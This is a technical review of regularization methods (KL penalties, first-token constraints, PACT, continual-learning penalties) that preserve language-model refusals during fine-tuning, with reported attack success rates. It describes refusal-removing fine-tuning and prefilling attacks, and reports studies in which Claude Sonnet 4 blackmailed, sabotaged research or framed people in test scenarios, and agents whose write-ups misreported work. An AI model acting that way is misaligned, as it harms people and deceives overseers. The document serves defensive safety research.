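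Most of these numbers also seem to carry little risk of misuse. Someone who downloads a model's weights can already remove many of its refusals with a handful of harmful examples, as Qi and colleagues did. Knowing the weight decay from pretraining would hardly make that easier.

Defences that a company applies to its customers' fine-tuning are a partial exception. If a company penalizes divergence from the safe model on a private set of prompts, publishing them could let a malicious customer aim for harmful behaviour that the prompts do not cover. The company could still publish the penalty's strength and a general description of the prompts, and show the prompts themselves to outside auditors under a confidentiality agreement.

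Developers have strong reasons to publish the basic settings, because these are useful to researchers and customers and reveal little that would help an attacker. The commercial objection is stronger for the largest companies, which could give the full record to regulators and independent testers and publish a shorter version.

### What a useful record would contain

Other fields have begun to set similar standards. *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026) recommends that researchers who use language models disclose the exact version, the hyperparameters and any further training, adapters or compression. For regularization and safety, a developer could record the following for each stage of training:

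1. **Starting point:** the exact checkpoint, and any adapters or merged models.
2. **Weight decay:** the rate, the weights exempt from it, the optimizer, the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and the number of steps.
3. **KL penalty:** the strength, the reference model, the prompts or text used to measure the divergence, and the scale of the rewards. The record should also give the estimator, whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss, and any adjustment for answer length.
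4. **Dropout:** the rate and the parts of the network it applies to, with an explicit zero if the developer did not use it.
5. **Stopping rule:** the number of epochs, the checkpoints compared, any averaging, and whether safety scores influenced the choice.
6. **Values in effect:** the settings logged by the software during the run, including defaults, with the version of each library.
7. **Safety results:** attack success and over-refusal rates before and after the stage, with the number of prompts and training runs.

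## Designing regularization to preserve safe behaviour

Researchers have designed several penalties to keep a model refusing harmful requests while it learns a new task. Some prevent most of the damage from partly harmful fine-tuning data and reduce task performance only slightly, though results vary widely between models and papers. A penalty can only preserve what the safe model already does, and good behaviour in new situations depends more on the safety data. Deliberate regularization is therefore most worthwhile for companies that fine-tune their own models on customers' data.

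### Shallow safety training

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of an answer, which they call shallow safety alignment. Given 330 harmful requests, Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize". The base model answered 68.6% of the requests harmfully, but only 2.1% when the researchers made it begin each answer with "I apologize, but I cannot". A model can therefore seem safe after learning little more than to begin its answers with a refusal.

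The chat model also continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer.

Ordinary safety training does little to teach a model to stop once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write example answers do not begin with harmful instructions and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never writes a harmful beginning, so it is rarely rewarded for recovering from one.

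Later fine-tuning can quickly undo a model's refusals. Qi, Panda and colleagues fine-tuned a chat model on 100 harmful examples, and its output probabilities changed most for the first few tokens of a response. The attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two fine-tuning steps and to 87.9% after six.

### Constraining the first tokens

If refusals depend on the first few tokens, a penalty on those tokens might be enough to protect them. For the token at position t, Qi, Panda and colleagues replace the usual loss with

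(2 / β_t) × ln(1 + (safe model's probability / new model's probability)^β_t)

The gradient is the ordinary SFT gradient multiplied by this weight:

2 / (1 + (new model's probability / safe model's probability)^β_t)

The weight starts at 1 and shrinks as the new model makes the token more likely than the safe model did. For a token to which the safe model gives a probability of 1%, the weights are:

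| New model's probability | β = 0.1 | β = 0.5 | β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.02 |
| 50% | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.0008 |

The researchers set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. The method needs only one number per training token from the safe model, which can be computed before training starts. But the weight never reaches zero, so the constraint slows the loss of refusals but does not rule it out.

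These are the results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over three runs. The last column compares the improvement on the new task with the improvement from ordinary SFT:

| Fine-tuning data | ASR after ordinary SFT | ASR with the constraint | Task improvement kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | Does not apply |
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 94% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99% |
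| School maths | 3.3% | 2.0% | 73% |

On summaries and database queries, the model learned nearly the whole task, so slower learning is unlikely to explain the lower attack success rate. On school maths, it learned noticeably less, and there was little loss of safety to prevent. Gemma-1.1-7B-IT lost almost no safety when fine-tuned on any of the three harmless datasets, with or without the constraint.

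### Protecting safety-related tokens

*Few Tokens, Big Leverage* introduces PACT, which protects particular tokens instead of positions. The paper identified these tokens by having Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answer harmful requests and comparing its probability for every token with the base model's. The 50 tokens with the largest average increase included "I", "cannot", "but" and "assistant". Raising their scores in the base model cut its attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, while raising the scores of random tokens had no such effect. Blocking the 50 tokens raised the attack success rate only to 41.5%, so the model could still avoid many harmful answers without them.

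During fine-tuning, the software minimizes

loss = cross-entropy + λ × KL divergence from the safe model over the 50 tokens

with λ at 3 and extra weight on the tokens that distinguish the safe model most. The printed formula leaves one point unclear. If the software rescales the new model's probabilities to add up to 1 over the 50 tokens, the penalty controls only their proportions. A model that cut "I" from 60% to 6% and "cannot" from 20% to 2% would then pay nothing extra. In the experiments, the scores of the 50 tokens did stay much closer to their original values than they did under ordinary fine-tuning.

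PACT also corrects a problem with using the safe model as the reference. When the safe model processes the beginning of a harmful training answer, it becomes less likely to refuse, so its predictions are a poor guide to safe behaviour. PACT mixes these predictions with those the safe model makes without the user's request in its input.

Correcting the reference lowered the attack success rate (ASR) more than the choice of tokens did. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to classify news articles, with harmful examples as 10% of the data, and added the parts of PACT one by one. The ASR on HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, was 73.0% with a KL penalty on the whole vocabulary and 69.0% with a penalty on only the 50 chosen tokens. Weighting the tokens cut it to 51.5%, and correcting the reference cut it to 10.5%. With the full method, which gradually weakens the correction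 later in the answer, the ASR was 13.5%. A KL penalty on the whole vocabulary might also have worked well with the correction, but the researchers did not test that combination.

They also retested the first-token constraint. Every run used 4,500 task examples and 500 harmful ones, and each cell gives the HarmBench ASR followed by task accuracy:

| Model and task | Ordinary SFT | First-token constraint | PACT |
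|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, school maths | 94.5% / 81.7% | 80.0% / 56.0% | 29.5% / 80.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, film reviews | 95.0% / 95.9% | 45.5% / 92.3% | 20.5% / 92.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, news articles | 95.0% / 89.9% | 45.5% / 89.3% | 13.5% / 89.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 87.0% / 75.6% | 78.5% / 77.6% | 0% / 75.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B, school maths | 86.0% / 75.7% | 42.5% / 78.6% | 14.5% / 79.8% |

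The first-token constraint did much worse here than in the original tests. In the first row, the model's maths score did not rise above its initial 56.6%, and the model still became unsafe. These runs lasted about 7,500 steps, which may have been long enough for the small remaining gradients to add up. The comparison may also favour PACT, since its developers chose the test and tuned their own method.

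### Limiting weights and internal activity together

Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, limit changes to both the weights and the model's internal activity. If a layer multiplies its input h by weights W, and we leave aside the layer's nonlinear step, its output changes by approximately

W × (change in h) + (change in W) × h

Suppose an output is the product of a weight W, which is 2, and an activation h, which is 1. Raising h to 1.5 adds 1 to the output, and raising W to 2.5 adds 0.5. Peng and colleagues conclude that if only one of the two is limited, changes in the other can still cause harm. This is less convincing for a method that limits every weight, because the same prompt would then produce nearly the same activations throughout the network. The conclusion fits their own weight limit better, since that covers only one matrix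 in each layer.

One way to limit weight changes is to record the inputs that reach a weight matrix when the model refuses harmful prompts, then remove the part of each update that would change the matrix's output on those inputs. For example, if those inputs all pointed along (1, 0), an update of (0.3, 0.4) to one row of the matrix would become (0, 0.4).

For the activity limit, Peng and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to find features linked to refusal, and minimize

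loss = task loss + λ × average squared change in those features on harmful prompts

Researchers fine-tuned four models on three harmless tasks using two limits. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, this cut the average share of harmful answers from 52.5% to 10.8% in Llama-2-7B and from 64.5% to 24.2% in Mistral-7B, with almost no loss of task accuracy. Each limit helped alone, but the two together worked best. High learning rates still did damage in a separate test, where the share of harmful answers rose from 35% to 68% as the rate increased to 0.0001.

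The method needs full access to the model and an autoencoder trained on about 100 million tokens. Its results are also hard to compare with those of other papers. After ordinary fine-tuning on the same film-review dataset, Peng and colleagues' version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers 59.9% of the time and Alssum and colleagues' version did so 6.2% of the time, but the two groups used different safety training, test prompts and judges.

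### Adjusting the penalty to the data

A fixed penalty restrains harmless and harmful examples equally. Goel and colleagues (2026) propose a penalty that rises with the estimated risk of the data. A simple version would be

λ = lowest λ + (highest λ − lowest λ) × estimated risk

where the risk runs from 0 to 1 and comes from a judge model or a classifier. With λ between 0.01 and 1, a batch with a risk of 0.05 would get a λ of about 0.06, and one with a risk of 0.9 would get about 0.9. Take a new token to which the safe model gives a probability of 1%. Under the weighted-average formula for a KL penalty on the training data, its final probability would be 94% in the first case and 53% in the second.

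The weak point is the estimate of risk. A classifier that detects harmful content would assign the weakest penalty to ordinary datasets such as Alpaca, which contain nothing harmful but can still damage refusals. It might also assign a strong penalty to legitimate data from a hospital or a security company. A developer can reduce the damage from ordinary datasets by setting the lowest λ well above zero. PACT adapts to some extent without a separate estimate, since its penalty was much larger on harmful examples than on task examples.

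### Penalties from continual learning

Continual learning is the study of how to train a model on one task after another without erasing the earlier ones. Alssum and colleagues treated safety as the first task and a customer's data as the second. One of the methods they tried, elastic weight consolidation (EWC), adds this penalty to the loss:

(λ / 2) × the sum of F × (weight − safe weight)²

F measures how sensitive the model's safety performance is to each weight. EWC is therefore a version of L2-SP that penalizes changes to important weights more heavily. A weight with an F of 1 can move ten times as far as one with an F of 100 for the same penalty.

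Learning without forgetting (LwF) instead penalizes changes in the model's last layer of internal activity on the customer's data. Dark experience replay (DER) stores some harmful requests with the safe model's raw scores for each token, then penalizes changes in those scores. The table gives the ASR followed by the task score for Llama-2-7B after harmless fine-tuning:

| Method | School maths | Film reviews | Python code |
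|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 66.0% / 24.8% | 6.2% / 95.4% | 46.4% / 20.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% / 23.8% | 1.6% / 92.2% | 8.7% / 8.5% |
| LwF | 2.7% / 20.4% | 2.1% / 94.5% | 4.3% / 18.9% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% / 22.6% | 1.6% / 95.4% | 0.4% / 20.7% |
| DER | 0.5% / 22.0% | 0.7% / 94.4% | 0.5% / 18.9% |

EWC was the weakest of these methods. It left most of the damage from maths training in place and more than halved the coding score. This may be because EWC measures each weight's importance only once, at the start, whereas Springer and colleagues argue that the sensitive directions change during fine-tuning.

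DER also kept ASR low, at 4.8%, when 30% of the data was harmful. LwF's ASR jumped to 55.6% when 20% was harmful. The results reported for LwF with 10% harmful data are identical to those for harmless data on both maths and film reviews, which may be a copying error.

The stored refusals also make the model more likely to refuse harmless requests. After training on maths with 10% harmful data, the DER model refused 14.4% of harmless but suspicious-looking requests, compared with 3.0% for LwF and 1.3% for ordinary SFT.

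### Safety and capability as the penalty grows

Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models*, analyse what happens as a penalty gets stronger. In their first case, a developer adds λ times the loss on a set of safety examples to the task loss. Because the original safety data may be secret, the examples may come from a substitute dataset. The theorems limit how far the trained model can fall short of the best possible loss:

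- **Safety shortfall:** at most a constant divided by λ, plus an amount that depends on how much the substitute differs from the original safety data.
- **Capability shortfall:** at most λ times the conflict between the two datasets. The conflict is the KL divergence between their answers, summed over the prompts they share and weighted by how common each prompt is in the safety data.

Suppose the constant is 0.5 and the substitute data add 0.2. Suppose also that 2% of the safety prompts appear in the task data, where the answers have a divergence of 5. The limits are then:

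| λ | Safety shortfall, at most | Capability shortfall, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.2 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.25 | 1 |

Better safety data can bring the limit on the safety shortfall below 0.2, which no increase in the penalty strength λ can do.

The results are upper limits, so they do not prove that every gain in safety must reduce capability. If the two datasets share no prompts, the limit on capability loss is zero. This assumes that the model can fit each prompt's ideal answers exactly, which ignores interference through shared weights.

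The second approach limits how far the weights can move from the safe model, as L2-SP does. The safety shortfall can then grow by at most the permitted distance times how sensitive the safety loss is to weight changes. In experiments with Llama-2-7B, this protected the original behaviour but limited learning more than the first approach did. The "safety" data were general instructions from ORCA, so the results are about preserving earlier training in general, not refusals.

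### Changing the data instead

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how changing the training data improved behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional scenarios that tempt an AI agent to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame a person for a crime. The model misbehaved 22% of the time. They think the main cause was that its safety training consisted mostly of chats without tool use.

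Training on about 10,000 scenarios similar to the test, in which the AI behaved well, reduced the rate of misbehaviour only to 15%. When the AI also reasoned about ethics in the example answers, the rate fell to about 3%, and a larger set of such examples reduced it to about 1%. A different dataset, in which the AI gives thoughtful advice to a user facing an ethical dilemma, did equally well with 28 times fewer tokens. The model trained on it also did better on a broad audit of its conduct than models trained on scenarios like the test. Without a final step in which Claude rewrote the advice to fit Anthropic's statement of its values, the rate was 19%.

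A KL penalty could not have produced this improvement, because with Claude Sonnet 4 as the reference model, it would have pulled later versions towards misbehaving 22% of the time.

Whether such gains last is less certain. Kutasov and colleagues also trained a smaller Claude model on documents about Anthropic's values, and the benefits survived reinforcement learning. But that reinforcement learning was meant to make the model harmless, so it was an easier test than a customer's fine-tuning. In *automated researchers mitigate alignment failures*, Anthropic notes that it did not test whether the reported alignment gains would persist through extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

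OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training on documents about misaligned AI made a model behave worse in similar situations, but the effect tended to disappear after the model learned to reason. In more realistic tests, models trained on documents about aligned AI scored about the same as those trained on documents about misaligned AI. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

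These findings are compatible if the details of the data matter a lot. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers et al., 2026) found that two models with identical alignment fine-tuning can adopt different values if they were trained on different documents at an earlier stage.

Changing the training data can also strengthen refusals against some attacks. Qi, Panda and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on examples that begin with part of a harmful answer and then switch to a refusal. This training reduced the attack success rate from 42.1% to 2.8% when they supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer. The refusals lasted only slightly better through harmless fine-tuning, and harmful fine-tuning could still remove them. On this evidence, developers can combine the two methods, using better data mainly to teach safe behaviour and a penalty mainly to keep it during a particular training run.

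### The case for deliberate use

The argument for choosing regularization with safety in mind has four premises:

1. Later training can remove safe behaviour, even when the data are harmless.
2. A penalty can prevent much of the loss and still let the model learn most new tasks.
3. The safe model's behaviour is good enough to keep.
4. The people who run the later training can apply the penalty and have a reason to do so.

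The first premise is well supported, but the amount of damage depends on the fine-tuning data. In the PACT experiments, fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on news articles without harmful examples raised its HarmBench attack success rate only from 7% to 8%. PACT lowered the rate to 6% but also reduced task accuracy by 2.3 points. A short trial run without a penalty would show whether there is any safety loss to prevent.

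Testing the second premise properly requires matched comparisons, and Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026) likewise argue that researchers should ground safety measurements of fine-tuned models in capability. Most experiments on these methods instead compare models at the end of training. But several report task scores close to those of ordinary fine-tuning, so slower learning is unlikely to explain the largest reductions in ASR.

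The third premise is doubtful for behaviour other than refusals. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes AI agents whose write-ups sometimes convince reviewers that the agents have done work they have not done. A broad KL penalty would help preserve this fault along with the refusals. The best response is to penalize divergence only on prompts where the safe model behaves well and to correct its faults with new data, which requires the developer to know where the faults are.

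Whether the fourth premise holds depends on who controls the training. In one experiment, broad misalignment returned when researchers removed a KL penalty and continued training on harmful data. People who download a model's weights can omit the penalty entirely, so no penalty of this kind will stop someone who wants a harmful model. But many users don't want one and accept their software's default settings. A library that applied a first-token constraint by default could protect some of their models without requiring them to collect safety data.

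When a behaviour resists change, faults in it, such as refusing legitimate medical questions, are also harder to correct. This objection is weaker if, as in the previous objection, a penalty protects a behaviour only while it is switched on, because the developer can switch it off to make corrections. It applies more to methods that would make the weights themselves resist change, and to choices that reduce plasticity. A developer who uses these should check that the model can still learn corrections.

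The most serious weakness is the narrow range of the tests. Most used models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and measured refusals of plainly harmful requests. The first-token constraint gave much worse results on newer models and a harder mix of data. It also depends on refusals being largely determined by the first few tokens. In a model that reasons at length before answering, the first five tokens belong to the reasoning, and an agent that blackmails someone may not use a standard opening that a penalty could block. The existing evidence supports using these methods to protect refusals in models like those tested, but it only justifies further testing on larger models and agents.

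### Who has most to gain

Companies that fine-tune their own models for customers have the strongest case for using the penalty. They have the safe model and control the training settings, but not the data. They can also apply the penalty to every fine-tuning job, so it matters less that the protection may end when the penalty is removed. Kaczér and colleagues designed their tests for this situation, and Qi, Panda and colleagues recommend constraints like their own for such services.

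If customers fine-tune the same model repeatedly, the company should keep the original safe model as the reference, so that small losses in safety do not add up across jobs. The company also needs to screen the data for harmful examples, since PACT still left Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with an attack success rate between 13.5% and 29.5% on HarmBench when a tenth of the examples were harmful. Customers whose data contradict the model's confident predictions should be offered a weaker penalty, with extra safety tests.

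These penalties are less useful to a developer training its own model, because it can also change the data. It can add safety examples to later stages, as Alssum and colleagues did with DER, and teach behaviour that the earlier model lacked. A penalty is most useful in a stage whose data include few harmful requests, such as reinforcement learning on maths, provided the developer measures divergence on a separate set of harmful requests.

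The benefit to customers who download a model depends on their aims and how much testing they can do. A company building a public chatbot has good reason to keep the model's refusals. It could start with a low learning rate and the first-token constraint, neither of which needs safety data, and compare the result with an ordinary fine-tuning run that reaches the same task score. Customers who use a fine-tuning service usually cannot add a penalty, but they can ask whether the service applies one and run their own safety tests on the model they get back.
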